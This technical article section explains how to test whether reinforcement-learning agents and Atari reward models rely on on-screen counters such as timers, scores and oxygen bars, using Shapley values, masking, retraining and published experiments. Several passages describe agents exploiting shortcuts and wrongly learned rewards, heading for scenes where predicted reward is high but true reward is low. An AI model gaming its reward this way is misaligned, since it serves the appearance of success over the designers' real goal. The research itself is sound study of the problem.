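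To see how the damage builds up, the tester can branch from a saved state, turn the mask on for k steps, then remove it and let the agent finish the game. With k = 1, this shows how masking a single frame affects the rest of the game, and a large loss means that one decision mattered a great deal. A loss that appears only at k = 50 comes from accumulated errors or from a critical moment that the shorter masks didn't reach. If the agent makes up the lost ground after the mask is removed, the errors were recoverable.

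To measure drift, the tester also saves states from games played with the mask on. The agent then continues from both sets of states, with and without the mask. These are invented points for the next 100 steps:

| Where the saved states come from | Ordinary display | Masked display |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 50 | 46 |
| Masked games | 30 | 27 |

The mask itself accounts for a loss of 3 or 4 points over this period (reading across), and the states it has led to account for about 20 (reading down). Most of the loss therefore comes from drift into those states, and restoring the display doesn't repair it. The states might be bad for any player or merely unfamiliar to this agent, and having a second competent player continue from them would help to tell which. Games that have already ended supply no saved states, so the tester has to count those deaths separately.

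### Effects on the action, the value estimate and the return

Hiding a counter can change the agent's action, its value estimate or the return it collects, and a change in one doesn't imply a change in the others. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) set out a way to measure the three separately, which they call behaviour, prediction and outcome.

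A Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are features, the separate pieces of information in the agent's observation. Each feature gets the average change in the result when it joins the features already known, over all the orders in which the features could join. With two features, the credit for the first is

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

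where v(C) is the result when the agent knows only the features in the set C. The credits always add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.

The three measurements differ only in what v stands for. For behaviour, it is the probability of an action, averaged over the states the agent visits that match the known features. For prediction, it is the value estimate, averaged in the same way. For outcome, it is the return the agent gets if it must act on partial information in one state and plays normally everywhere else.

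Their running example is a vehicle that follows road signs through two junctions. Each sign shows a direction and a distance. Every move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. At the first junction the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but both roads lead to the goal by routes of equal length. At the second it points left and shows 2 miles, and a right turn takes the vehicle off the map. The results are:

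| Junction and measurement | Neither feature known | Both known | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First, value estimate | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| First, return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second, value estimate | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second, return | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

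The first sign determines which way the vehicle turns and lowers its value estimate, but doesn't affect the return. At the second junction, without the sign, the vehicle turns the wrong way half the time and gets −1 instead of 9, so the return falls to an average of 4.

A value estimate can also depend on a feature that affects neither the action nor the return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a small grid where the best move from every square is north. In one corner, the vertical coordinate gets a credit of −0.5 for the value estimate because it indicates that the goal is further away than average. The agent goes north whether or not it receives the coordinate, so the coordinate contributes nothing to performance. A lives display could have the same role in an Atari game.

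Their noughts-and-crosses example has the opposite pattern. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw, the value estimate is always 0, and no square gets any credit for the estimate. But in a position where the agent has to block, hiding the opponent's two marks can lose the game, and those squares get the most credit for the return. A tester who measured only the value estimate would conclude that the opponent's marks don't matter.

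These credits don't directly show whether a network uses a counter. The vehicle follows only the arrow, but the distance gets half the credit because 10 miles always appears with a right arrow and 2 miles with a left one, so the distance alone is enough to work out the turn. For the same reason, the score in Breakout would get credit for information that the missing bricks also supply, even if the score pixels had no connections to the rest of the network.

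The alternative is to fill in an unknown feature with values drawn independently of the other features. A feature that the policy never uses then gets no credit. But this can create impossible combinations, such as a left arrow with 10 miles, and Beechey and colleagues prefer the first version because the agent's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They also reject a fixed placeholder, since an agent has no reason to treat it as a sign of missing information unless it trained with one. Independent replacement is better suited to testing whether an agent reads a counter, and the borrowed scores in the protocol above work similarly.

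The full calculation has to cover every subset of features, and 16 features have 65,536 subsets. A version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states was near the limit of what Beechey and colleagues could compute exactly, so treating each pixel of an Atari screen as a feature is infeasible. A tester can instead treat the whole counter as one feature and group the rest of the screen into a few others.

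Beechey and Şimşek (2025) reduce the computation by training networks to estimate the credits for many states at once (*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*). Return remains the hardest of the three to estimate. Recorded games can be reused, but they may contain few or none of the moves that an agent with partial information would make, and collecting new games requires the agent to play more. Action probabilities and value estimates don't have this problem because they are averages of the network's outputs over states that the agent already visits.

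### One hidden step or a whole hidden game

The measure of return described above hides a feature in only one state. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining agent behaviour, describes this local version and a global one, which restricts the agent's information in every state. The local version resembles a one-step branch from a saved state, and the global one a whole-episode test. The two can give very different results for the same counter.

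*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small game that makes the difference easy to calculate. The agent starts in state A and can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 point for every further step there. The game ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best plan is to stay in A and jump on the last step.

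Suppose the game lasts 10 steps and the agent plays perfectly when it can see the timer, earning 1 point. It jumps on one of its ten steps in A, so when the timer is hidden, the averaging rule makes it jump with probability 0.1. If the timer is hidden only on the first step, the agent waits nine times in ten and still earns 1 point, but one time in ten it jumps and ends with −8, so its expected return is 0.1. If the timer is hidden throughout, the expected return is about −2.8.

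A tester also can't find the effect of hiding the timer for a whole game by adding up one-step tests. Hiding the timer on one step at a time lowers the score by an average of 0.54 points, which adds up to 5.4 over the ten steps, while hiding it for the whole game lowers the score by 3.8. The average misses how the effect accumulates across steps, and the total counts several early jumps although an agent can make only one.

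An agent that trained without the timer would do best to stay in A and earn 0. So the return of −2.8 isn't the best possible without the timer. It comes from a policy that relies on the timer and hasn't had a chance to adapt. (The next section covers agents that train with the counter hidden.)

### Timers and gauges that a good player reads

Playing the jumping game well involves relying on the timer. Pardo and colleagues argue that when a task has a real time limit, the time remaining is part of the game's state, because two otherwise identical positions can require different actions depending on the time left. Agents that don't receive the time remaining can't tell these positions apart during training and can learn poor policies.

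In another of their games, one extra step of time can change the best action. The agent sits in a queue of cars and has to reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 chance of a crash, which ends the game. Suppose the exit is one place ahead. With one step left, the agent should overtake, since 0.8 is better than 0.5. With two steps left, it should wait first and then overtake if necessary, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking at once and trying again if that fails gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. If covering the timer didn't change an agent's play, the agent would be doing something wrong, unless it was keeping track of the time in some other way.

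Whether reliance on a timer is legitimate also depends on the purpose of the time limit. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward for 300 steps. The agent that received the time remaining learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, since falling afterward no longer mattered. This is a good strategy if the task is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. The same network, using the timer in the same way, would be taking a shortcut if the designers added the limit only to keep training episodes short and want a robot that keeps hopping.

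A timer can affect an agent's value estimate without changing the best action. In a pole-balancing task of 1,000 steps, the agent given the time remaining learned that the expected return declines as the end approaches, while the agent without this information learned a constant estimate. Keeping the pole upright takes much the same movements at step 10 as at step 900.

Playing Seaquest well requires tracking the oxygen bar. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent whose network learns one attention map for its policy and another for its value estimate. Each map multiplies the features that feed the corresponding output. In their example frames, the policy's map highlights the oxygen bar when oxygen is low and the agent moves up. After the submarine has refilled at the surface,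 the map no longer highlights the bar. The value estimate falls as the oxygen runs down.

A competent agent should do this, whereas the Seaquest agent mentioned earlier mostly suffocated. But the evidence consists of examples in which attention, low oxygen and upward movement occur together. Itaya and colleagues take the fall in the value estimate to mean that the agent recognised oxygen as a source of score, which goes too far. Oxygen adds nothing to the score by itself, and the estimate should fall simply because a submarine short of air is in danger.

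A tester could draw the oxygen bar nearly empty while the tank is full. An agent that reads the bar should surface too early, and will lose a life if it has no diver aboard. The previous section proposed the reverse test, a full bar while the oxygen runs out. An agent that surfaces on a fixed schedule would ignore both false bars. Ordinary play would not distinguish it from an agent that reads the bar, because both would look equally competent.

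### Agents that remember

Such a schedule is possible for Itaya and colleagues' agent because its network carries information from one step to the next. More generally, masking a timer may not reveal that an agent with memory uses it. The agent may read the starting time once and count down internally. Covering the timer from step 50 onwards would then not change how the agent plays, even though it depended on the display at the start.

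Covering the timer from the first frame prevents that reading, but the agent may still know the limit. Pardo and colleagues point out that when the limit never varies, the agent needs only the elapsed time, which it can measure from the start of the episode. If every training game lasted 300 steps, an agent with memory could learn to count to 300. Masking the timer would then have no effect, which would correctly indicate that the agent doesn't need the display, but not that its behaviour is independent of time.

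The test is more informative if the tester varies the real limit between games, so that counting from the start isn't enough. The tester can also make the display disagree with the agent's count. Suppose the hopping robot has memory and trained with a 300-step limit, and at step 200 the timer jumps from 100 steps remaining to 50. A robot that relies on the display should make its final leap near step 250, while one that counts should leap near step 300. It is better for the altered timer to show too little time than too much, because a robot that reads a timer showing too much would never leap, and a confused robot might not leap either.

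An agent without memory has more reason to depend on a counter, because its frame stack covers only a few moments while a displayed score records the whole game so far. In a deterministic game, such an agent could use the score as its clock. An agent with memory could follow the same policy in the same game by keeping an internal count, and pass every masking test.

An agent without memory can still roughly estimate the time from cues other than a clock. Pardo and colleagues give the distance travelled as one example, and list such cues among the reasons why agents often perform fairly well without a timer. In Amidar, the passages already covered would be such a cue. The tester can check for a substitute by masking the counter and the suspected cue separately and then together. If the return stays at 200 under each mask alone but falls to 120 under both, either source is enough, provided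 that the player doesn't also need the cue for other reasons.

Memory also complicates the saved-state comparisons. A saved state has to include the agent's memory as well as the game, because a restored game with a blank memory is another unfamiliar input. In the drift test, the memory from a masked game also contains the effects of the mask, so restoring the display doesn't immediately return the agent to normal. Pairing the masked game's state with the memory from its unmasked partner would separate the mask's effect on the game from its effect on the agent's memory, but only near the beginning, while the two games are still almost the same and the memory still matches the state.

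## Training with the counter hidden

The tests in the previous section mask a counter for an agent that learned to play with it visible, which shows whether that particular agent uses the counter. An experimenter can instead train a new agent with the counter hidden from the start. This shows whether an agent can learn the task without the counter and, if the experimenter also tests on new levels, whether having the counter in view made the first agent generalise worse.

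The two tests can give very different results. In the jumping game, masking the timer lowered the trained agent's score by 3.8 points, but an agent without memory loses only 1 point when it is trained without the timer. The timer's information is therefore worth 1 point, and the other 2.8 points come from the trained agent's failure to adapt.

### Removing a feature and retraining

Hooker and colleagues introduced this kind of test for image classifiers as ROAR ("remove and retrain"), to grade saliency maps without the unfamiliar-input effect. The experimenter makes a map for every image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour in both the training and test images, and trains a new network from scratch. Because the new network is trained on images that contain the fill, a drop in accuracy can't come from the fill being unfamiliar. If accuracy falls further than it does after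 removing random pixels, the highest-ranked pixels held information that the rest of the image can't replace.

If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been useless, or the new network may have learned to use something else. Retraining therefore tests the data more than the original network, so Sourget and colleagues needed a separate test to show that networks trained on full X-rays use information outside the lungs.

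These points apply to agents too, but an agent also generates its own training data. Masking photographs doesn't change which photographs are in the training set, but an agent that can't read the counter acts differently from early in training, so it reaches different parts of the game and learns from different experience. If its return is lower, the cause may be that experience rather than the missing information. Training two agents to imitate the same recorded games, one with the counter visible and one with it hidden, would remove this difference, although agents that learn from reward might respond differently to losing the counter.

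### Sonic without its timer

Song, Jiang and colleagues tried this with the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The player runs and jumps through each level from left to right, and the top-left corner of the screen shows the score, the time and the number of rings collected. The researchers rewarded their agents for moving forward and trained them on 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000. They then tested the agents on 11 new levels, from several starting positions, without further training.

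Saliency maps made with the method of Greydanus and colleagues highlighted the timer, along with clouds and background textures. The background moves backwards as Sonic moves forwards, so it indicates progress through the level, as the timer does. An agent that received only the display still reached 5,000 in training.

The researchers also trained agents on the normal picture with a black rectangle over the display. They used two networks: NatureCNN, a small one of the kind DQN uses, and IMPALA, a deeper one. (The name IMPALA here refers only to the network, not to the training method.) These are the average rewards on the new levels:

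| Network | Display visible | Display covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 (8.5%) |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 (10.6%) |

The standard deviation between training runs was 40. With three runs per condition, the standard error of each gain would be about 33, so both gains are probably real. They are small compared with the drop from 5,000 in training to roughly 1,100 on new levels. Those two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test games start from various points, but the display probably accounts for only a small part of the agents' difficulty with new levels.

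The experiment bears on three claims, with different evidence for each. The first is that the timer is enough to do well on the training levels. The agent that received only the display supports this, but it is puzzling that a timer alone would be enough. The timer starts from zero on every level, so an agent can't use it to identify which of the 47 levels it is playing. Perhaps a single timed routine of running and jumping earns 5,000 on average, or perhaps the agent also used the score and the rings, which change at different moments on different levels. It is unclear which, because the 2019 version calls the visible region the scoreboard, while Song, Jiang and colleagues (2020) call it the timer in the published version. Training an agent on a blank screen would show how much reward is available without any on-screen information.

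The claim that the ordinary agent uses the timer is based on the saliency maps, but a blur map can highlight a counter that affects only the value estimate. Showing an ordinary agent the wrong time on a training level would test the claim directly.

The rewards in the table support the claim that hiding the display helps on new levels, but they don't show why. Training stopped at a reward of 5,000 rather than after a fixed number of frames, so agents with the display covered may have trained for longer and met more varied situations. Covering any part of the picture might also make a network less dependent on details. Training other agents with the same rectangle over an unimportant part of the picture would test the second explanation.

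The benefit may also depend on the rules of the test. Nichol and colleagues, who created the benchmark in *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), let an agent play each test level for a million steps and averaged its reward over all the episodes. A visible timer might help an agent that keeps learning during those steps, because it could use the timer to memorise the new level. Song and colleagues tested a fixed policy, which could not learn the level this way.

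### General and level-specific parts of the picture

Song and colleagues use the term observational overfitting for an agent's reliance on features of its observations that have no bearing on how the game works. They write the picture on level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the underlying state, such as the positions of objects. The function f produces the part of the picture that depends on the state in the same way on every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function g_θ produces the part that differs between levels, such as the background, and h combines them into one image.

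"Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning" suggests that Sonic's display belongs to g, the part of the observation that varies between levels without affecting the game, but it fits only loosely. In the formal model, the game stays the same and only its appearance changes. In Sonic, the digits look the same on every level, but the best action at a given time changes because the course is different. The model is therefore an analogy for the Sonic result.

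A small example shows why good training results can hide this problem. Suppose that on the training level f and g both equal s, which is also the correct action. The agent's action is k₁f + k₂g, so any weights that add up to 1 are perfect. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent raises them at the same rate and stops at 0.5 each. On a new level where g is unrelated to s, half of the agent's action is noise. If g is absent during training, k₁ must rise to 1, and the agent plays the new level perfectly.

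Song and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem, in which the state had 100 dimensions and the level-specific part had 1,000 dimensions. The gap between training and new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific dimensions.

In a simple control task, Song and colleagues also trained networks on g alone, much like the Sonic agent that received only the display. NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorise even 2. When both parts were visible, the order reversed for generalisation, and the larger IMPALA did best. So an agent may fail to learn from a counter alone because of its network, even if the counter contains enough information.

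### A frame counter added to Pong

In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) added a counter to Pong, which makes the result easier to interpret than in Sonic. The counter was a white bar along the top of the screen that grew by one pixel per frame. The game always ran the same way and ended at the first point. They also added a decorative image, computed from the positions of the ball and paddles, in one of two styles that varied between games.

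The researchers trained agents on four versions of this input. In one test, they delayed the start of play by 1 to 21 frames without advancing the bar, so the bar no longer matched the game. In another, they changed the style of the decoration. The table gives the regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best return available, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| What the agent received | Training | Delayed start | New decoration |
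|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.001 | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| Everything except the counter | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| The game only | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| The counter only | 0.023 | 0.954 | 0.023 |

The counter was enough to play the training game almost perfectly. Agents that received everything failed when the counter was out of step, while those trained without it were unaffected, so the counter evidently caused the failures. Hiding it prevented them but left the agents just as dependent on the decoration. The shortcut is very easy to learn in this set-up because the game is short and always runs the same way, so an agent needs to memorise only one sequence. Agents may rely on a counter much less in an ordinary game.

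Hüyük and colleagues also split the regret into two parts. An agent's early layers, the encoder ρ, turn the image into features, and its later layers, π, turn the features into actions. If V is the expected return, V* is the best possible return, and ρ₀ and π₀ are the trained layers, then

recognition regret = V* − max_π V(ρ₀, π)

decision regret = max_π V(ρ₀, π) − V(ρ₀, π₀)

Recognition regret is the loss that remains with the best possible later layers, because the features lack information the agent needs. Decision regret is the loss from using the available features badly. In the jumping game, if the mask counts as part of the encoder, the recognition regret is 1 and the decision regret is 2.8.

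The researchers estimate the two parts of the regret under new conditions by freezing the encoder and retraining only the later layers in those conditions. The resulting improvement is the decision regret, and any further improvement from retraining the whole network is the recognition regret.

For the agents that received everything, decision regret made up 0.652 of the 0.655 lost on delayed starts. Their encoders still passed on enough about the ball and paddles that retraining only the later layers repaired them. For the counter-only agents, recognition regret made up 0.737 of the 0.954 lost, because the counter didn't show where the ball was.

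The split in regret depends on the test as well as on the agent. In a worked example in the appendix, an encoder reads only a clock, and the new game always starts from the same unfamiliar state. The later layers can learn a new timed sequence when retrained, so all of the regret counts as decision regret. In Pong, the delay varied from game to game, so no timed sequence could work every time, and an encoder that also read only a clock got the opposite diagnosis.

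### Masks that keep only the objects

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) presents OCCAM, a method that hides much more of the screen than a counter. It finds the objects in each frame and blacks out everything else during both training and play. One version keeps the objects' appearance, and another replaces each object with a white box. A score display is blacked out unless the detector treats it as an object. The experiments don't isolate the effect of hiding the display, so they are evidence only about hiding scenery.

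Blüml and colleagues' results in Pong show that hiding part of the screen can change how an agent uses what is still visible. On Lazy Enemy, the variation in which the opponent's paddle stops moving, the score of an agent trained with PPO on the full picture fell from 21 to −4.4. The score of an agent trained with only the objects visible fell from 21 to 20, so it relied less on the opponent's paddle even though it could still see it. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the mask and the network's preference for local patterns led this agent to follow the ball, which touches its own paddle. An experimenter who hides a timer during training therefore can't assume that only the agent's use of the timer will change.

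In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks. The OCCAM masks remove the river. The table gives average scores on the original game and on a version in which the river is a straight channel of constant width:

| What the agent received | Original river | Straight river |
|---|---|---|
| The full picture | 7,849 | 6,689 |
| Objects with their appearance | 7,939 | 2,904 |
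| White boxes | 8,077 | 2,705 |

The agents lost almost two thirds of their score on a different river, apparently because they had learned the course of the original one by playing it. Tests on the original river alone would have made the banks seem unnecessary. In the Sonic experiment, by contrast, hiding part of the picture improved play on new levels. In both cases, the experimenters needed new levels to tell whether the hidden part was useful.

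Masks can also be based on how people play. In *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) trained one network to predict where people had recently looked while playing six Atari games, and another to select the parts of the screen that best predicted the players' actions. Agents with the action-based masks learned slightly better and more steadily than agents without masks, and did significantly better than agents with gaze-based masks. A gaze-based mask could easily miss a counter, since a player may glance at it once and remember the number, or notice it without looking straight at it.

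Krauss and Yairi switched off interface elements and score indicators before training these networks, to prevent overreliance on anything outside the main scene. This was a precaution, so their results don't show whether it helped. It could also have removed information the players used. Seaquest was one of the six games, and if the oxygen bar was among the elements switched off, the network had to account for players' decisions to surface even though its input lacked the display that prompted them.

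### When hiding a counter should hurt

Hiding a counter should lower an agent's return if the best action depends on the number and the agent can't work it out from the rest of the screen or from memory. The legitimate timers in the previous section meet both conditions. Few games require the displayed score for choosing a move, so hiding it usually shouldn't lower return. The next section reports how Atari policies did when trained without it.

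Hiding a counter that the task requires can also lead an agent to learn a shortcut. Hüyük and colleagues demonstrated this with a maze in which the agent had to get through a locked door in one of three places. In training, the colour of the door and its key indicated the place, but in the test both were always grey. Agents trained without the colours had zero regret in the test. Other agents trained with false doors that concealed the real one, so they could locate it only by the colour. Their regret was 0.070 in training and 0.837 in the test. If an experimenter covered the oxygen bar in Seaquest but left the score visible, an agent might similarly learn to surface whenever the score had risen by a certain amount.

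A counter can help an agent learn even when it doesn't affect the best action. In the pole-balancing task of the previous section, the agent without the timer learned a constant value estimate. For a perfect agent earning 1 point per step with no discounting, that estimate would be about 500, while the remaining return falls from 1,000 to 1. Methods such as A2C and PPO evaluate an action by comparing what follows with the value estimate, so early actions appear about 500 points better than expected and late ones about 500 worse, even though the agent played equally well throughout. These errors make learning noisier and may slow it down.

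An experimenter can avoid this by using separate networks for the policy and the value estimate and hiding the counter only from the policy network. The agent needs only the policy network during play.

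## Reward models that read the score

A displayed score rarely helps an agent choose its next move, but it can make the reward very easy to predict. This matters when the reward comes from a reward model, a network that estimates the reward from the picture. Researchers use reward models for tasks whose goal nobody can write as a formula. They train the network on people's judgements or on examples of behaviour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent to maximize the predicted reward.

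Atari games are convenient for testing reward models because an experimenter can compare the predictions with the game's real rewards. But the games also show the score on screen. A reward model that receives a frame stack could predict 1 if the digits changed between the two newest images and 0 if they didn't. An agent trained on this rule would learn to score points. The tasks that need a reward model have no scoreboard, though, so success in Atari would be poor evidence that the method works on them.

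### When the digits change

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models for Breakout and Seaquest and examined what the models depended on. They recorded an expert policy playing each game and labelled each step 1 if the policy scored a point and 0 otherwise. They then trained a convolutional network by regression to predict the label from the four latest images. Learning from these labels should be easier than learning from people, whose judgements contain mistakes.

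Maps made with the local blur method showed that the Breakout model was most sensitive to the ball. That is reasonable, since the ball's position relative to the bricks helps predict whether it will soon score. In Seaquest, the most consistently salient region was the on-screen score.

Michaud and colleagues trace the difference to when each game updates its display. Seaquest changes the digits on the same step as it pays the reward, and Breakout changes them one step later. If a player scores a single point at step 11, the sequence is:

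| Step | Reward | Seaquest display | Breakout display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Old score | Old score |
| 11 | 1 | New score | Old score |
| 12 | 0 | New score | New score |

At step 11, the two newest Seaquest images show different digits, so the network can predict the reward by detecting the change, without being able to read the digits. In Breakout, the two newest images show the same digits at that step. A model that relied on a change in the digits would predict 1 at step 12, when the correct answer is 0, so training pushes it to use the ball instead.

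The explanation is convincing, but it rests on comparing two games that differ in many ways besides timing. Delaying Seaquest's score display by one step and training another model would test it directly. If the explanation is right, the new model should depend less on the score and more on torpedoes and enemies.

Michaud and colleagues removed the score from both games and reran the existing models. The Breakout model still gave 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest model's predictions became much noisier. So the maps had correctly identified which model relied on the score display.

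If the Seaquest model only checked whether the digits changed, it should output a steady 0 when there are no digits, rather than noise. It may combine the score with other cues, or the missing display may be an unfamiliar input. Freezing the score, as in the whole-episode tests, would help to separate these explanations.

### Policies trained with and without the score

A noisy reward model may still be good enough to train an agent. To find out, Michaud and colleagues trained policies with PPO for 10 million steps, using either the game's true reward or the learned one. All the learned rewards came from models trained with the score visible. In the rows without the score, both the policy and the reward model received pictures that lacked it. The first two columns of figures are the returns they report, measured in true reward, and the last is the ratio between them:

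| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

In Seaquest, removing the score reduced the return of the policy trained on the true reward by 47%, from 1,746 to 934, even though no reward model was involved in its training. The return of the policy trained on the learned reward fell by 24%, from 712 to 540, and this fall may therefore not be due to the reward model losing its main cue. In Breakout, where the reward model's predictions hardly changed, returns fell by 28% with the true reward and 37% with the learned one.

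I wouldn't take these figures at face value, though they suggest that removing the score did relatively more harm to the learned reward in Breakout than in Seaquest, the opposite of what we would expect from the maps. The table's caption refers to "a PPO policy", and the paper gives neither the number of training runs nor any measure of spread, so each figure may come from a single run. Atari results can vary a lot from run to run. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes Breakout as especially noisy because the score depends so much on whether the agent discovers how to tunnel behind the wall. One run in which the agent happened to discover this could account for the gap between 258.5 and 360.3.

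If the fall under the true reward is real, the score must have helped the policy learn, perhaps by making its value estimates more accurate, as the timer did in the pole-balancing task. The experiment can't confirm this.

Hiding the score from both the policy and the reward model changes two things at once. The two are separate networks, so an experimenter can send them different images. Hiding the score from the policy in every run, and from the reward model in only half of them, would isolate the reward model's dependence on it. With several runs of each kind, the experimenter could tell a real difference from chance.

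The largest loss in Breakout occurred with the score still on screen. The policy trained on the learned reward reached only 39% of the other policy's return, although the reward model's predictions looked right on the recorded sequence. The model had learned from an expert's games, so its predictions may not be accurate in situations that an expert avoids, where a beginner spends much of its time.

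### Wrong rewards and good policies

Michaud and colleagues use a gridworld, a small game on a grid of squares, to show more clearly how a reward model can be badly wrong and still train a good policy. The agent moves around an 11 × 11 picture and gets a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The reward model receives the picture before each move, s, and the picture after it, s′. The true rule finds the goal in s and checks whether the agent covers it in s′.

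A gradient map showed that the trained model was sensitive almost entirely to s′. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a simpler rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible in s′, and 1 if none is. During training the two rules always agree, because the only goal block disappears exactly when the agent covers it. To test their guess, they made pictures on which the rules disagree:

| Edited picture | True reward | Model's output |
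|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent covers one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent covers one | 1 | Well below 0 |

These results support the guess, and the last one also shows that extra goal blocks lower the output further. The map alone could not have shown this, because it indicated where the model was sensitive but not what it computed.

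The researchers then used this reward model to train a policy in a version of the game with goal blocks in both corners. In this version, the model gave roughly 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. All its outputs were wrong or nearly so, yet the policy earned almost the same return as one trained on the true reward.

The reason is that a policy depends on how rewards compare with each other, not on their absolute size. Suppose the model outputs 0 at a goal and −0.2 elsewhere. This is the true reward R multiplied by 0.2, minus 0.2 at every step. Over a game of T steps, the total is

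Σ R̂ = 0.2 · Σ R − 0.2 · T

If every game lasts equally long, the last term is the same for all policies, so the best policy under R is also the best under R̂. If the game ends when the agent reaches the goal, the subtraction encourages it to finish sooner. Adding 0.2 instead could have led the agent to wander about, because that would earn more reward than finishing.

A less obvious harmless change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum of these extra rewards over a long game, each later state's Φ is added on one move and subtracted on the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The total for every route from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same even though every individual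 reward may have changed.

A small change in reward can affect an agent's behavior more than a large one. If two final states give rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, multiplying both by a hundred doesn't change which one the agent prefers, but swapping them sends it to the wrong one. A saliency map gives far more weight to the multiplication. Maps of value estimates have the same problem. Michaud and colleagues suggest starting from EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions that ignores harmless differences such as scaling. But EPIC needs the true reward for comparison, and people train reward models because they don't have it.

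In Seaquest, the effect on the agent depends on what kind of errors the missing score introduced into the reward model's predictions. Errors unrelated to the agent's behaviour mostly slow down learning. But the model's output is a fixed function of the picture, so it may consistently overestimate the reward in certain scenes, such as empty water, and an agent can learn to seek those scenes out. A plot of predictions on recorded play doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error.

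The gridworld policy was also lucky not to encounter an object like the one Michaud and colleagues describe, which would remove every goal block when the agent touched it. The learned model would then output 1 although the agent had achieved nothing, and a policy trained on it would head for the object. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that failures of this type were common in their experiments. Training on a wrongly learned reward generally led policies into situations unlike those the reward model had learned from, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features in the observation made the problem worse, and a counter is often such a feature.

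### Blacking out the score in advance

Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning in Atari. The main earlier projects had already done so. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The model r̂ scores every step, and the difference between the totals for clips 1 and 2 determines the predicted choice:

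P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)]

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts r̂ to make the choices people actually made more probable.

Even with Breakout's delayed display, a visible score could be a useful shortcut for a reward model that learns from clip totals instead of individual steps. Clips in the Atari experiments had 25 steps, and a model that detected each point one step late would still get the total right unless a point fell at the edge of the clip. That would affect roughly one point in 25 at either end.

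Christiano and colleagues replaced the score with a black background in all seven of their games, because a model could use it "to trivially infer the reward". They also covered the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues note that Enduro awards points at a rate proportional to the car's speed, so the speedometer practically displays the current reward. Christiano and colleagues withheld the usual signals for losing a life or ending a game from the agents, since these also reveal how well play is going.

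Ibarz and colleagues also blacked out the score, and found by accident that an agent can be very sensitive to the mask itself. Their agents learned partly from recordings of an expert. When the mask on the recordings was slightly out of line with the mask on the agent's own games, scores dropped to zero in the games where agents relied most on the recordings. Adding noise and other regularisation to make the agent more robust hurt performance. The network could probably distinguish the recordings from its own play by the edge of the mask, so what it learned from the expert may not have carried over. Anyone comparing masked conditions should check that the masks match to the pixel.

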